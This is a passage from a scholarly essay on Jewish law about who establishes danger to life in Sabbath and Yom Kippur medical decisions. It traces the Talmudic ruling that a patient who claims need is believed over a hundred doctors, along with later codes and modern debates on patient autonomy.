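# Whose judgment establishes danger to life in Sabbath medical decisions

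## Sabbath law, danger to life and the people who may judge it

Halakha, Jewish religious law, forbids work on the Sabbath and eating and drinking on Yom Kippur, the Day of Atonement. Both prohibitions give way when a human life is, or may be, in danger. The Hebrew term for this principle is *pikuach nefesh*, usually translated "saving a life". To apply it, someone has to judge whether a particular person is in danger, and the patient, the doctor and the family may disagree.

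Suppose a man who is ill on Yom Kippur tells his daughter that he must eat, but his doctor says he doesn't need to. If he could fast safely, feeding him would help him break one of the gravest prohibitions in the law, but if he is in danger, he may die without food. Under the codes, she should feed him, because a patient's claim of need prevails over a doctor's opinion. The ruling is less certain if the doctor believes that food would harm the man, or if the man is known to worry about his health without cause.

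The case raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is what the law requires once a danger exists, such as how much the man may eat, whether his daughter may cook for him, and who should do the cooking. The second is who establishes that the danger exists. Rabbis have disputed both, but a person can know every answer to the first and still not know whether those answers apply to the patient.

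### What the two days forbid

Sabbath law bans thirty-nine categories of creative work, according to a study sheet on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. They include cooking, lighting a fire, putting one out, and carrying things between private and public ground. Rabbis hold that these bans come from the Torah, and they added lesser bans of their own, which they set aside more readily.

Yom Kippur has the same bans on work as the Sabbath and adds a fast. Anyone who deliberately eats an amount of food about the size of a date incurs *karet*, a "cutting off" at God's hands. Smaller amounts are also forbidden but don't carry that penalty, and this difference affects how patients are fed. In *Section 618 Laws Relating to a Sick Person on Yom Kippur*, part of a code from around 1800, Shneur Zalman of Liadi tells attendants who feed a patient on expert advice to give portions roughly two-thirds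 the size of an egg, and to wait between portions for as long as it takes to eat three or four eggs. If the doctors think these portions are too small, or are unsure, the patient gets everything he needs at once.

### The layers of the law

A rabbi ruling on a case today draws on texts from many centuries, and mostly interprets the older ones rather than repealing them. The earliest is the Mishnah, a collection of rulings edited in Palestine around 200 CE. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Yoma 8.4*, the Mishnah's rule for the Yom Kippur fast is that a sick person eats on the advice of experts or, if there are none, on his own judgment until he says "enough".

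Two Talmuds record later debates on the Mishnah. The Jerusalem Talmud dates from about 400 CE. The Babylonian Talmud took shape over the following two centuries and carries more authority. A reference such as "Yoma 85b" gives a tractate of the Babylonian Talmud (Yoma is the one on Yom Kippur), a leaf and a side. Hadran's *Yoma 83* translates the passage of this Talmud in which Rabbi Yannai puts the sick person's claim of need above the doctor's denial. Early digests later reduced the debates to decisions. One of them, in Posen Library's *Decided Laws (Halakhot pesukot)*, gives the Mishnah's rule and Yannai's side by side with hardly any argument.

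Medieval authorities reorganised this material and disagreed about it. Maimonides (1138–1204), himself a physician, arranged the whole of the law by subject in the Mishneh Torah. Nachmanides (1194–1270), a Catalan rabbi, collected the rules on illness in a treatise that survives in full, and Sefaria's *Torat HaAdam, The Gate of Malady, The Matter of Danger* has the relevant part in English. Joseph Karo finished the Shulchan Aruch, the code on which most later rulings build, in Safed in 1563. Its section 328 covers illness on the Sabbath and section 618 covers illness on Yom Kippur. Moses Isserles added notes for the Jews of northern and eastern Europe, and commentators have written on the code ever since. The most widely used commentary is the Mishnah Berurah (1884–1907). From the early Middle Ages to the present, rabbis have also written responsa, which are answers to individual questions,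 and new medical situations usually enter the law through them.

### Why a possible danger is enough

The Talmud's discussion of why saving a life overrides the Sabbath starts with a story (Yoma 85a, in Sefaria's translation). Rabbi Yishmael, Rabbi Akiva and Rabbi Elazar ben Azarya were walking along a road when someone asked how they knew that it did. Rabbi Yishmael argued from the law on burglars. The Torah lets a householder kill a burglar who tunnels in, although nobody knows whether the burglar has come to steal or to kill. If that doubt can justify killing, he reasoned, then saving a life can surely justify breaking the Sabbath.

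Six more proofs follow. Akiva reasons from the Temple service and Elazar from circumcision. Another rabbi reads "it is holy for you" to mean that the Sabbath is in human hands, and Shimon ben Menasya argues for breaking one Sabbath for a man so that he may keep many. Last, Shmuel quotes Leviticus 18:5, which says that a person is to keep the commandments and "live by them", and adds that he is not to die by them.

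The Talmud prefers Shmuel's proof because it covers doubtful as well as definite danger. Sheilot's *Desecrating Shabbat for Various Mental Disorders*, an article from a rabbinic question-and-answer site, explains that the other six proofs are open to objection and establish the rule only for definite danger. Shneur Zalman writes in *Chapter 328* of his code that the verse requires certainty that a person will live through keeping a commandment, so an observance that might kill him fails the condition, even if it probably would not.

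The choice of proof matters when a dying man is trapped under a collapsed wall. The law has rescuers dig for him even if he has only a short while to live, whereas Shimon ben Menasya's reasoning might allow them to leave him, since he will keep no more Sabbaths. In *Section 329 For Whose Sake May the Shabbos Be Desecrated*, Shneur Zalman repeats the Talmud's example of a courtyard with nine non-Jews and one Jew, where rubble falls on someone and nobody knows on whom. The ancient rule concerned Jewish lives (later rabbis found other grounds for treating everyone), but rescuers dig even though the odds are nine to one against the victim being Jewish. Only three prohibitions hold even when a life is at stake, and Sefaria's *Pikuach Nefesh* gives the early list as idolatry, sexual sins and murder.

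The Mishnah gives the example of a man with a pain in his throat, who may take medicine on the Sabbath because his life may be in danger. Rav, a third-century teacher, extended this to doubts about a future Sabbath, in the passage that Sefaria quotes from Yoma 84b. If a patient needs eight days of treatment and the first is a Sabbath, treatment starts at once, even though waiting until evening would mean breaking one Sabbath instead of two. Maimonides, in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Sabbath 2*, would allow breaking a hundred Sabbaths if the danger lasted that long. Speed is part of the duty, and Nachmanides cites the Jerusalem Talmud's statement that a person who stops to ask permission sheds blood. However, Shneur Zalman allows a breach of the Sabbath only for a remedy that is common knowledge or that a professional gives, though a known remedy need not be certain to work.

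The contemporary Israeli rabbi Eliezer Melamed offers two tests for danger to life, neither of which puts a number on the risk. His *Danger to Life Supersedes Shabbat* includes distant risks, and its test is whether doctors consider an illness dangerous and people drop everything to deal with it. His *Who Determines Danger?* gives another test for doctors unsure about a fasting patient. The doctor imagines learning on Yom Kippur that the patient is fasting, and asks himself whether he would drive for ten minutes, itself a violation of the day, to tell the patient to eat. If he would, there is a real danger. This is a clever way to make the doctor gauge his own worry, but it measures his readiness to act as much as the patient's risk, and Melamed limits it to the average doctor, neither lazy nor fond of rushing about.

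### Why rulings travel between the fast and the Sabbath

Melamed uses a question about driving on the Sabbath to decide whether a patient may eat on Yom Kippur. The same verse and the same treatment of doubt govern both days, and rabbis have reasoned from one to the other since antiquity. In the Jerusalem Talmud, a patient says he can fast, and his doctor says he does not know. Rabbi Abbahu, in Rabbi Yohanan's name, calls this a doubtful danger and applies the rule that such a doubt overrides the Sabbath. Conversely, Maimonides has only one sentence about disagreeing physicians in his Sabbath laws, and the modern notes refer the reader to his Yom Kippur laws for the detail.

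Nachmanides applies the Sabbath rules for childbirth to the Yom Kippur fast. For three days after a birth, others break the Sabbath for the mother whether or not she asks. Until the seventh day they do so unless she says she doesn't need it, and until the thirtieth they ask a non-Jew to do the work. Nachmanides therefore exempts her from fasting if Yom Kippur falls within three days of the birth, and relies on her own word until the seventh day. The She'iltot, an eighth-century work, had forbidden her to fast for the full thirty days. Nachmanides rejects this ruling. He argues that the Mishnah lets a new mother wear shoes on Yom Kippur, but eating that day is punishable by *karet*, so a concession about shoes does not automatically extend to food.

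The days still differ in practice, because the patient performs the forbidden act himself when he eats on the fast, while somebody else must often perform it for him on the Sabbath.

### Three grades of illness

Maimonides treats the Sabbath as a weekday for all the needs of a patient who is, or may be, in danger. People light and put out lamps for the patient, slaughter, bake, cook, and heat water for drinking or washing. Maimonides wants leading scholars to do this work themselves, so that nobody learns to take the Sabbath lightly. Isserles prefers that a non-Jew do it if that causes no delay.

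This disagreement rests on an older one about whether danger merely overrides the Sabbath or lifts it altogether. Suppose a patient needs meat and only non-kosher meat is ready. If the Sabbath is merely overridden, he should eat what is there, because slaughtering an animal would be a further breach. If the Sabbath is lifted, someone should slaughter a kosher animal for him, as Karo rules. The patient eats meat on either view. The older dispute concerns what the law requires once there is a danger, and does not affect who may declare one.

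The second grade is illness without danger. The notes to Maimonides define it as illness that confines a person to bed or, as Isserles adds, weakens the whole body. The household may ask a non-Jew to cook, bake or fetch medicine, which the rabbis otherwise forbid. Jews may give any help that involves no forbidden work, but commentators disagree about whether they may also break a rabbinic prohibition. Such a patient fasts on Yom Kippur.

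The law permits less for someone with mere discomfort, a minor ailment or an ache in one limb than for patients in the first two grades. The rabbis forbade him even to take medicine, although swallowing a remedy is not work. *Section 328 The Laws Governing Care for the Sick on Shabbos*, again by Shneur Zalman, explains that if people could treat themselves freely, somebody would end up grinding ingredients, which is one of the thirty-nine categories of forbidden work. The line between the first grade and the second matters most, because a Jew may do almost anything for a patient in the first but no work that the Torah forbids for a patient in the second.

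### Conditions that need nobody's judgment

The law defines some conditions as dangerous in advance. Karo rules in section 328 that an internal wound is dangerous even when no expert is present and the patient says nothing, and that people should do whatever they would do for it on a weekday. "Internal" means from the lips inward for Maimonides and from the teeth inward for Karo. Pain alone does not qualify. A wound on the back of the hand or foot is treated the same way as an internal one. In the Talmud, Ravina objected when he found Rav Ashi bathing his foot in vinegar on the Sabbath after a donkey had trodden on it, and learned that feet were an exception. Maimonides adds very high fever, several eye diseases, a swallowed leech, and the bite of a rabid dog or a possibly deadly snake.

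For other external wounds, Nachmanides requires somebody to ask the expert or the patient, and forbids breaking the Sabbath until one of them says that it is necessary or that there may be danger. He treats an internal wound as dangerous even if neither has said anything.

Zackary Berger (2018), in *The Medical Cosmology of Halakha*, sorted the conditions in section 328 by the kind of person whom the text connects with each, and did the same for the Mishnah Berurah. Berger, a physician and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, arrived at roughly this division:

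| Person | Shulchan Aruch | Mishnah Berurah |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson, or nobody specified | Internal sores; wounds on the back of the hand or foot; eye pain or discharge; swallowed leech; dangerous bites; wounds from iron; high fever; abscesses; outside wounds; general pains | The same, with gum disease and scurvy among the internal sores |
| Expert | Non-internal and outside wounds | The same, and all life-endangering diseases |
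| Physician | Outside wounds | The same, and all life-endangering diseases |
| Sick person | Non-internal wounds | The same |
| Non-Jew | An endangered body part; internal sores, including tooth extraction | The same |

Berger had expected physicians to dominate the list and the sick person's opinion to count for little, but he found Karo trusting laypeople with some of the most serious conditions. He reads section 328 as a scheme of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, meant for a household where someone has just fallen ill. The people in the room need to know how serious the illness is and what to do now, but they do not need a diagnosis. He suggests, while calling it speculation, that physicians have a larger role in the later texts because medicine had become a far more powerful institution by the nineteenth century.

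The triage reading fits Karo's list well, since the list includes leeches and dog bites. The historical suggestion is weaker. In the Mishnah, experts already decide who eats, and Nachmanides was referring external wounds to them three centuries before Karo, so the Mishnah Berurah may only be stating more fully what Karo put briefly. The table also mixes people who judge a danger with people who treat it. The non-Jew appears there mainly because he may do the work.

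None of these presumptions would help the daughter on Yom Kippur. Even if her father's illness is internal, Nachmanides drops the presumption of danger once a doctor says that no breach is needed. Her father's doctor has said so, which leaves her with only the two men's statements to go on.

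## Why a patient who claims need is believed over doctors

The daughter may feed her father because of an argument that takes up most of Yoma 83a, a page of the Babylonian Talmud. The argument starts from a rule in the Mishnah that seems to leave the decision to experts. It concludes that a patient who claims need is believed over a hundred doctors, although the rabbis do not formally change the rule. Unnamed editors assembled the passage from the sayings of earlier rabbis and added the objections and replies that connect them.

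### The argument on Yoma 83a

The Mishnah lets the patient's own word decide only if no experts are present. Klapper (2021), in *Yom Kippur Reader*, says the plain meaning is that experts judge best whether someone is ill enough to eat on Yom Kippur, and that the patient's opinion is enough when nobody better is available. Berger and Cahan (2016), in *Patient Autonomy in Talmudic Context*, instead think the Mishnah was about how much the patient eats. In their reading, the patient's word is second best because experts can name the smallest sufficient amount, while a hungry patient will probably overestimate it.

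Rabbi Yannai, who taught in the third century, ruled on an open disagreement about whether the patient needs food at all, and put the patient's claim above the doctor's denial. The reason in the printed text is half a verse from Proverbs (14:10), "The heart knows the bitterness of its soul", which English writers often shorten to "the heart knows its own bitterness". The editors object that the ruling is obvious. They answer that someone might have trusted the doctor, as the more certain of the two, and Yannai had to rule that out. (When the doctor says the patient must eat and the patient denies it, Yannai follows the doctor.)

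Believing the patient over doctors conflicts with the Mishnah, which has experts decide who eats. By that rule, the patient's word should not be enough when a doctor is present. The editors reply that the rule applies only to a patient who says he does *not* need food, so it has no bearing on one who asks for it. But the Mishnah continues that without experts the patient eats on his own word, which must mean he has said he needs to. The opening clause about experts should then also concern a patient who says he needs food.

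The editors avoid this problem by declaring that words are missing from the Mishnah. In their restored version, the experts decide if the patient denies need. If he claims need and only one doctor disagrees, his own word is enough for him to eat. Two doctors can overrule him, because this version reads the Mishnah's plural "experts" as requiring at least two.

Mar bar Rav Ashi, a fifth-century Babylonian rabbi, rejected the quorum. He held that whenever a patient says "I need", people listen to him, even if a hundred others say he doesn't, because the heart knows the bitterness of its soul. The editors also raise the Mishnah's last clause against him, since it seems to credit the patient only when no experts are present. They answer that when a patient claims need, there are, in Hadran's translation, "no experts there at all", however many doctors are present. The phrase presumably referred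 to a place without a doctor in the Mishnah, but the editors take it to mean that only the patient is an expert on whether he needs to eat.

This reading of the Mishnah is strained. The editors twice had to supply words that the text doesn't contain, so they must have thought the conclusion justified doing so.

### The Jerusalem Talmud's shorter route

The Jerusalem Talmud has the same two rulings in a simpler form. In Sefaria's translation, if the patient says he can fast and the doctor says he can't, people listen to the doctor. If the doctor says the patient can fast and the patient says he can't, people listen to the patient. The rabbis give no reason for either ruling and don't quote a verse about the heart. They discuss only one case further, Rabbi Abbahu's doubtful danger, in which the doctor doesn't know.

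Berger and Cahan infer, probably rightly, that doubt decides the other two cases as well. If a doctor's not knowing whether the patient can fast is enough to end the fast, a definite statement by either the doctor or the patient that the patient cannot fast must be enough too. Their opinions then carry equal weight, and whichever of them says there is a danger prevails.

Abbahu bases the rule about doubt on a verse, not on what a patient can feel. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Yoma.8.5* he derives it, again in Rabbi Yohanan's name, from the first word of "Only you shall keep My Sabbaths". The rabbis read "only" as a sign that a law has an exception, and Abbahu identified the exception here as a possible danger to life.

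### Two reasons for one ruling

Both Talmuds rule that a patient who says he needs food is fed, but their printed texts give different arguments for this ruling.

According to the doubt argument, any real chance of danger to life sets the fast aside. A sick person who says he needs food has given some evidence of danger. A doctor's denial weakens that evidence but cannot rule out the danger, so the patient eats even if the doctor knows more than he does.

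The self-knowledge argument makes a stronger claim for the patient, that he eats because he knows he must. Whether he needs food depends on something that he feels and the doctor cannot observe. A doctor who says "he doesn't need it" lacks the most important evidence, and so does a second doctor who agrees. Klapper explains Mar bar Rav Ashi's position in these terms, saying that the patient and the doctors reach their opinions through "different epistemologies", so it makes no sense to count them as votes on the same question.

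In the ordinary case both arguments lead to a meal. They separate in less ordinary ones.

| Case | Doubt alone | Self-knowledge alone | Ruling in the later codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient claims need, one doctor denies it | Feed | Feed | Feed |
| Patient claims need, many doctors deny it | Depends on whether a majority can remove a doubt | Feed | Feed |
| Patient claims need, doctors say food will harm him | No clear answer | Feed | Feed, though authorities disagree |
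| Patient doesn't know, doctor denies need | Feed, if his uncertainty counts as a doctor's would | Don't feed | Don't feed |
| Patient denies need, doctor claims it | Feed | Don't feed, unless illness has clouded his self-knowledge | Feed |

The case of the hundred doctors doesn't clearly distinguish between the arguments. Klapper writes that the doubt rule is usually understood to permit breaking the law for a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, and perhaps for one in a million. With a threshold that low, even a hundred denials might not rule out the danger, particularly since doctors with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Berger and Cahan accept that doubt alone could have justified feeding this patient.

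The Babylonian editors gave the patient less benefit of the doubt. In their account of Yannai, two doctors who deny the need outweigh the one patient who claims it, so a majority can settle a doubt. Mar bar Rav Ashi wanted the patient to eat even then, so he relied on the verse, which gave a reason that didn't depend on the number of doctors.

A better test is the case where doctors say that eating will itself injure the patient. Eating and fasting may then both be dangerous, so a rule to avoid danger doesn't settle which he should do. Shneur Zalman's *Laws Relating to a Sick Person on Yom Kippur* and the Mishnah Berurah nevertheless follow the patient. This makes sense if he knows something about his need that the doctors don't, but it is hard to justify by doubt about the danger.

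Shneur Zalman treats a doctor's uncertainty differently from an ordinary patient's. When a doctor says he doesn't know whether the patient must eat, the patient eats, even if the patient denies needing to. Shneur Zalman reasons that the doctor's definite warning would have been enough, so his uncertainty is enough too. The same reasoning ought to cover the patient, whose definite claim would also have been enough. Yet if an ordinary patient says "I don't know" and a doctor sees no need, Shneur Zalman has him fast, because most patients are not knowledgeable about their illness. If the patient is himself an expert doctor and understands the illness, his "I don't know" counts as a doctor's, and he eats.

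This ruling is consistent with both the self-knowledge argument and the doubt argument. The ordinary patient may have authority only over what he feels, in which case he has nothing to report if he feels nothing definite. But the ruling also fits the doubt argument, because an uninformed person's ignorance is no evidence of danger. Shneur Zalman likewise gives no weight to a doctor who says he isn't familiar with the illness. The ruling does show that Shneur Zalman never thought patients were generally better informed than doctors, since he prefers their word only when they definitely report a need.

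Doubt explains the last row of the table more simply than self-knowledge does. The principle that whoever reports a danger prevails covers both the patient who claims need and the patient who denies it. Self-knowledge explains why the first patient is believed, but to explain why the second is not, we must also assume that illness has confused him.

### What the manuscripts suggest

On the printed page of Yoma 83a, the verse appears after Yannai's ruling, in Mar bar Rav Ashi's, and in the editors' defence of Mar bar Rav Ashi. Klapper reports that several manuscripts lack it after Yannai's ruling, and thinks a scribe could easily have copied it there by mistake from further down. He had noticed that the two halves of the ruling don't match. One rests on a biblical verse and the other on a phrase in everyday Aramaic, and the editors call only one half obvious. He wrote two passages to show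 what a balanced version might look like, and in one, doubt supports both halves.

In some medieval rabbis' copies, the editors objected instead that Yannai's ruling is obvious *because* the case is one of doubtful danger. The reply, which does not involve the doctor's superior knowledge, is that without Yannai's ruling someone might have dismissed the patient as a terrified man who imagines that he will die unless he eats.

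Even the standard wording allows for this. Posen Library's *The Talmud on Observing the Fast* brackets every phrase that the modern translator, Adin Steinsaltz, added to make the terse Aramaic readable. Outside the brackets, the objection is the single word "obvious". Steinsaltz added the explanation that a person obviously knows himself better than anyone else does. He also added that the sick man knows the intensity of his pain and weakness, a gloss that readers of the English could easily take for the Talmud's own account of what the heart knows.

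Yannai may therefore have been thinking about doubt, as the rabbis of the Jerusalem Talmud seem to have been. Berger and Cahan argue that the Babylonian version removed doubt from both halves of his ruling and gave each a new reason, but their contrast between the two Talmuds depends on the printed text. The contrast is much better supported for Mar bar Rav Ashi, whose whole ruling consists of the hundred doctors and the verse.

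### The ruling and the reminder

Karo adopted Mar bar Rav Ashi's position, including the figure of a hundred. In Shulchan Aruch 618:1, he writes that if the patient says "I need", people listen to him even if a hundred doctors say he doesn't. The Freehof Institute's *Pikuaḥ Nefesh on Yom Kippur* gives the text in Hebrew and English.

Medieval rabbis disagreed about how much the patient must say. In the copies with the frightened patient, he thinks, "if I don't eat, I will die", and one rabbi, whose name was probably Isaac, concluded that the patient must say he might die. Rabbeinu Tam, the leading French authority of the twelfth century, disagreed. Klapper quotes his retort, "Are ill people prophets?!", and his view that the words express a fear of getting sicker. Asher ben Yehiel, known as the Rosh, agreed with Rabbeinu Tam, writing that doctors say the illness may get worse and become dangerous,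 not that a patient may die if he doesn't eat.

The codes followed the Rosh. Karo requires only that a doctor say the illness may worsen and endanger the patient, and Shneur Zalman doesn't require the patient to mention danger. It is enough for the patient to say "Give me food" or "I cannot bear the fast because of my sickness".

Klapper concludes that the Rosh would let a sick person eat even when there is objectively no chance that fasting will kill him, which goes further than the Rosh's words require. Shneur Zalman adopts the same leniency about a doctor's wording, but explains it by the fear that an illness may become deadly if it worsens. On his explanation, the law still requires a danger to life, but people don't have to state it.

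Someone must tell the patient what day it is before he is fed because, as the Mishnah Berurah explains, he may have forgotten. If he still asks for food, nobody questions him further, because "the heart knows its own bitterness" and because Jews do not presume that people are wicked. Shneur Zalman says that a patient who obviously knows what day it is should be fed at once, without the reminder.

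The Sefaria text of the Jerusalem Talmud describes a similar, older practice. Two pregnant women with a craving for food come before Rabbi Tarfon on Yom Kippur, and he sends two students to tell them that it is the Great Fast. One woman grows calm at the news and the other doesn't. Here too, the announcement tests whether a reminder of the day is enough to calm the craving.

The reminder also makes the patient's request stronger evidence of need. A man who asks for soup without knowing the date shows only that he is hungry. If he knows that it is Yom Kippur, believes that eating could bring him *karet*, and asks anyway, he has probably found the fast more than he can bear. According to a ruling translated on the blog Daat Torah (2011), a sick person who knows that it is the Sabbath or a holy day and still says he has to eat shows that he cannot endure his condition. Shneur Zalman likewise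 writes that the patient "certainly" needs food because he knows the day and still asks.

This third consideration is compatible with either of the others. It makes the patient's sincerity likely, but a sincere patient may still be mistaken about his body. It is also weaker for a person who would have eaten on Yom Kippur even in good health. The Mishnah Berurah partly addresses this weakness by refusing to presume wickedness, though it does so as a rule of charity rather than on evidence.

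The daughter only has to tell her father that today is Yom Kippur. If he still says he needs to eat, she brings him food.

### A right to choose, or a witness people must believe

Modern writers on medical ethics have found a principle of patient autonomy in this passage. Hadran's summary even says that for Mar bar Rav Ashi "patient autonomy supersedes all". "Patient autonomy" is a modern phrase that could mean either that the patient may decide what happens to him or that others must accept his account of his condition.

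Berger and Cahan wrote their article partly to dispute the narrower account of autonomy in Jewish law that the philosopher David Shatz gave in 1997. As they report it, Shatz held that Jewish law involves the patient mainly for practical reasons. In his view, when the right treatment is uncertain, no decision is uniquely rational, so nobody is entitled to decide for the patient. He considered the patient's personal values irrelevant because the law has already fixed the values that count. But he also thought that Jewish law sometimes gives patients more power than secular ethics does. He argued that secular bioethicists respect a choice only if it truly expresses the patient's values and understanding, while Jewish writers let the patient decide without checking this.

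Berger and Cahan answer that Shatz has mistaken why secular writers want patients to choose in accordance with their values. The purpose is to let patients take part in more decisions, including those on which the doctor already has a firm opinion. This condition mostly creates work for doctors, who have to explain the diagnosis and the options. Berger and Cahan largely concede Shatz's other point, that Jewish texts usually assume there is a correct treatment and that a patient who resists it has a non-medical motive, such as a wish to keep the Sabbath.

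They present Yoma 83a as an exception. They argue that Mar bar Rav Ashi could have fed the patient on grounds of doubt, but appealed instead to a kind of knowledge that medical training cannot supply. They conclude that this knowledge gives the patient a right, "at least within certain parameters", to determine what is best for himself. They add that doctors should seek out his view, and that the same reasoning could extend to harder choices, such as whether to prolong life when that means continued pain.

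The passage supports Berger and Cahan's point about knowledge, at least for Mar bar Rav Ashi. It also counts against Shatz's view as they present it, because the patient eats even though the hundred doctors are certain and all agree. But the inference from knowledge to a right is Berger and Cahan's own, and several features of the texts are evidence against it.

A patient who says "I need" is making a factual claim, rather than expressing a wish or a decision. Drisha (2023), a handout of sources on rabbinic authority and personal autonomy, literally translates the Mishnah as saying that they feed a sick person "according to experts" and otherwise "according to himself". Experts who approve the meal are giving an opinion about his condition, and since the phrasing is the same for both, the natural inference is that he is too. When the editors later count doctors on each side, they compare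 this to weighing witnesses and estimating sums of money, which are both ways of finding out a fact.

Shneur Zalman's instructions about portions on Yom Kippur let the patient judge the risk to his life, but don't give him a general right to choose whether to eat. A patient who eats only on a doctor's word gets small amounts at intervals. A patient who knows for himself that he must eat has food set in front of him and decides how much to take, and the attendants tell him how to decide. If he knows or suspects that small portions would leave him in danger, he should eat a full amount. Otherwise, he should eat less than that at intervals. A right to choose would include a right to refuse, which a patient who needs food does not have.

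*Is There Patient Autonomy in Halacha?*, an article on medical ethics, points out that the secular doctrine of patient autonomy assumes that people own their bodies. It contrasts this with Maimonides' statement that a murder victim's soul belongs to God and not to the relative who seeks vengeance. On that view, the patient cannot claim the last word on the grounds that he owns his body.

Still, the patient's claim carries more weight than ordinary testimony, which judges can question and other witnesses can contradict. The Mishnah Berurah allows no more questions after the reminder, and Karo lets no number of doctors contradict the patient. The rabbis gave him something close to final authority over one fact, whether he needs to eat. The Kitzur Shulchan Aruch, a popular nineteenth-century digest, sets the same limit. In the translation on hebrewbible.app's page on Proverbs 14:10, the patient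 is the best judge of his own condition "in regard to food and drink". A patient can feel that he is fainting from hunger, but it is much less clear that he can feel which drug he needs.

### Libson's history of the change

In *The Heart Knows its Own Bitterness* (2016), the legal scholar Ayelet Hoffmann Libson places the passage in a longer history. She argues that early rabbinic law upheld the authority of experts, but later rabbis held that only the patient could make critical decisions about prolonging his life, in light of his physical and psychological needs and desires. She connects this change with ideas about consciousness and the self emerging among the rabbis' Christian contemporaries. In her account, as people came to credit individuals with a richer inner life, the rabbis came to think individuals could recognise their own needs.

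Hoffmann Libson extends the argument in her book *Law and Self-Knowledge in the Talmud*, which describes rabbis who took over the authority of the hereditary priests through their learning. This makes the outcome on Yoma 83a more surprising, because men whose own position rested on expertise might have been expected to side with the doctors. In later chapters, Hoffmann Libson traces what she calls an "inward turn" through topics including bodily sensation, suffering and a wife's autonomy.

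The order of opinions on the page supports Libson's history. The Mishnah puts experts first, Yannai in the editors' version lets the patient overrule one doctor, and Mar bar Rav Ashi, in the fifth century, lets him overrule any number. But by about 400 the rabbis of the Jerusalem Talmud already preferred the patient's claim to the doctor's denial, without mentioning the heart. Doubt is therefore enough to explain why the patient prevails over a single doctor, without a new idea of the self. Libson's history best explains the later step, when Mar bar Rav Ashi set the doctors aside altogether and gave inner knowledge as his reason.

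Her description of that step also goes beyond the passage by having patients decide on the basis of their "desires". Nobody on Yoma 83a asks what the patient desires. A single page of Talmud can show that the rabbis' thinking changed at about the right time for Christian influence, but not where the change came from. The book's wider range of cases is better suited to that question.

### The verse outside medicine

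Non-Orthodox writers have also applied the verse outside medicine. In a 2022 law review article, Laynie Soloman and Russell Pearce use it as one of two principles for a "liberatory" approach to Jewish law, in which people harmed by the traditional rules help to make new ones from their own experience. Their main example is a project by transgender Jews at Svara, a yeshiva (a school for Talmud study) where Soloman taught. Drawing on Libson, they take "no experts there" to mean that no expert exists who could overrule the person concerned. Judaism Unbound's podcast *The Oral Talmud* treats the passage as a core text of the same school. In the podcast, Benay Lappe finds "a wink" in the passage, a sign that the rabbis knew how radical they were being.

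The editors' rewriting of the Mishnah gives Lappe good grounds for that, but Soloman and Pearce's principle differs from the medical rule. The law already exempts people who may be in danger from the Yom Kippur fast, and a sick man's word establishes that he is one of them. He doesn't dispute the fast or ask anyone to revise it. Soloman and Pearce want a person's self-knowledge to help decide what the law should be, which requires an argument about who may make law, and Yoma 83a does not contain one.

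## Why a patient who denies danger is not believed

Suppose instead that the father says he can fast and the doctor says he must eat. His daughter should still feed him, this time on the doctor's word. Yannai ruled this way in the second half of his saying on Yoma 83a, and the codes agree. In a modern restatement, *חולה ביום הכיפורים* ("A Sick Person on Yom Kippur"), Abraham (2024) tells readers to believe a doctor, Jewish or not, who says the patient must eat, even if the patient disagrees. The rabbis had to explain why a patient's heart seems to know its own bitterness when he asks for food but not when he declines it.

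### A stupor brought on by illness

The Talmud explains, in Aramaic, that *tunba* has taken hold of the patient. Klapper translates the word as "stupor" and Sefaria as "confusion". In Sefaria's *Ohr Zarua, Volume II 280*, the thirteenth-century rabbi Isaac of Vienna explains it as a foolishness that seized the man because of his illness. Translators also differ over how sure the rabbis were. In Berger and Cahan's version, confusion "must have" seized the patient, while the Steinsaltz Center writes that it "may have" overcome him. The Aramaic has neither qualification and states that he is confused.

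The patient's confusion (*tunba*) must be a presumption, because Yannai was ruling on every patient who might deny danger, and none of the texts tells anyone to examine him. Later rabbis held this presumption with different degrees of confidence. Nachmanides bases it on frequency. In the Hebrew text on Sefaria, he writes that *tunba* is common in a sick person, but the English translation there makes this an assumption about why this patient speaks as he does. Shneur Zalman claims less in *Laws Relating to a Sick Person on Yom Kippur*. He writes that the patient *may* have spoken out of confusion, being too weak to feel how ill he is, and that this possibility is enough when a life is at stake.

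Shneur Zalman's wording also suggests why a patient's sense of his own condition can be trusted when he reports danger but not when he denies it. A patient who says he cannot go on is reporting something he feels, but one who feels nothing wrong may be either well or too weak to notice.

Klapper reports that several manuscripts of the Talmud, after attributing the patient's denial to a stupor, add that when a life is in doubt, one rules leniently. One manuscript in Munich has an exchange in which the editors call the ruling obvious and reply that someone might have thought the patient knew better than the doctor. Sefaria's *Maggid Mishneh on Mishneh Torah, Rest on the Tenth of Tishrei 2:8* shows that the Maggid Mishneh, a fourteenth-century commentary on Maimonides, quotes the Talmud with the same addition about doubt. In these versions, the possibility that the patient is wrong is enough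 to set aside his denial, and nobody has to establish that he is confused.

### How much a denial counts

A sick person's denial of need changes the outcome in several rulings, so the law does not treat everyone who denies need as confused. People may normally treat an internal wound on the Sabbath without asking anyone, but according to Nachmanides, quoted in Sefaria's *Maggid Mishneh on Mishneh Torah, Sabbath 2:5*, they may not break the Sabbath for one if the patient or a doctor says there is no need. A patient's denial can therefore override the law's presumption of danger, as long as no doctor contradicts him. A new mother's denial has a similar effect between the third and seventh days after the birth.

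A patient's denial can also decide a case in which two doctors disagree. Karo rules in section 618 that a patient eats if one doctor says he must and another says he needn't. If the patient also says he needn't eat, he fasts. Shneur Zalman explains that once a doctor shares the patient's opinion, people no longer attribute it to confusion. Nachmanides, explaining the view of authorities who settled such disagreements by majority, writes that a patient who says he needn't eat counts as one ordinary expert.

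Counted this way, the father's denial and one doctor's claim of danger are one opinion on each side. The danger is therefore in doubt, so he eats. If a second doctor agrees with the father, the opinions are two to one against danger, and he fasts. Both rulings follow without assuming that the father is confused, so the stupor explains less than its place in the Talmud suggests.

A patient may also admit that the fast is hard on him and deny only that it will kill him. Isaac of Vienna records a dispute about this between Isaac ben Samuel and Rabbeinu Tam. Isaac ben Samuel thought that a patient knows more about his need for food than the people around him do, so they may not feed him if he says that going without it won't put his life in danger. Rabbeinu Tam would feed him even if he stood and shouted that he wasn't going to die, as long as the people around him judged that he couldn't bear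 the fast. (In another reading of the text, the patient himself says that he can't bear it.) Rabbeinu Tam pointed out that the law allows breaches of the Sabbath for sick people and for internal wounds, although most sick people recover and most internal wounds aren't fatal. The codes followed his more lenient view.

### Whether a lucid patient may refuse

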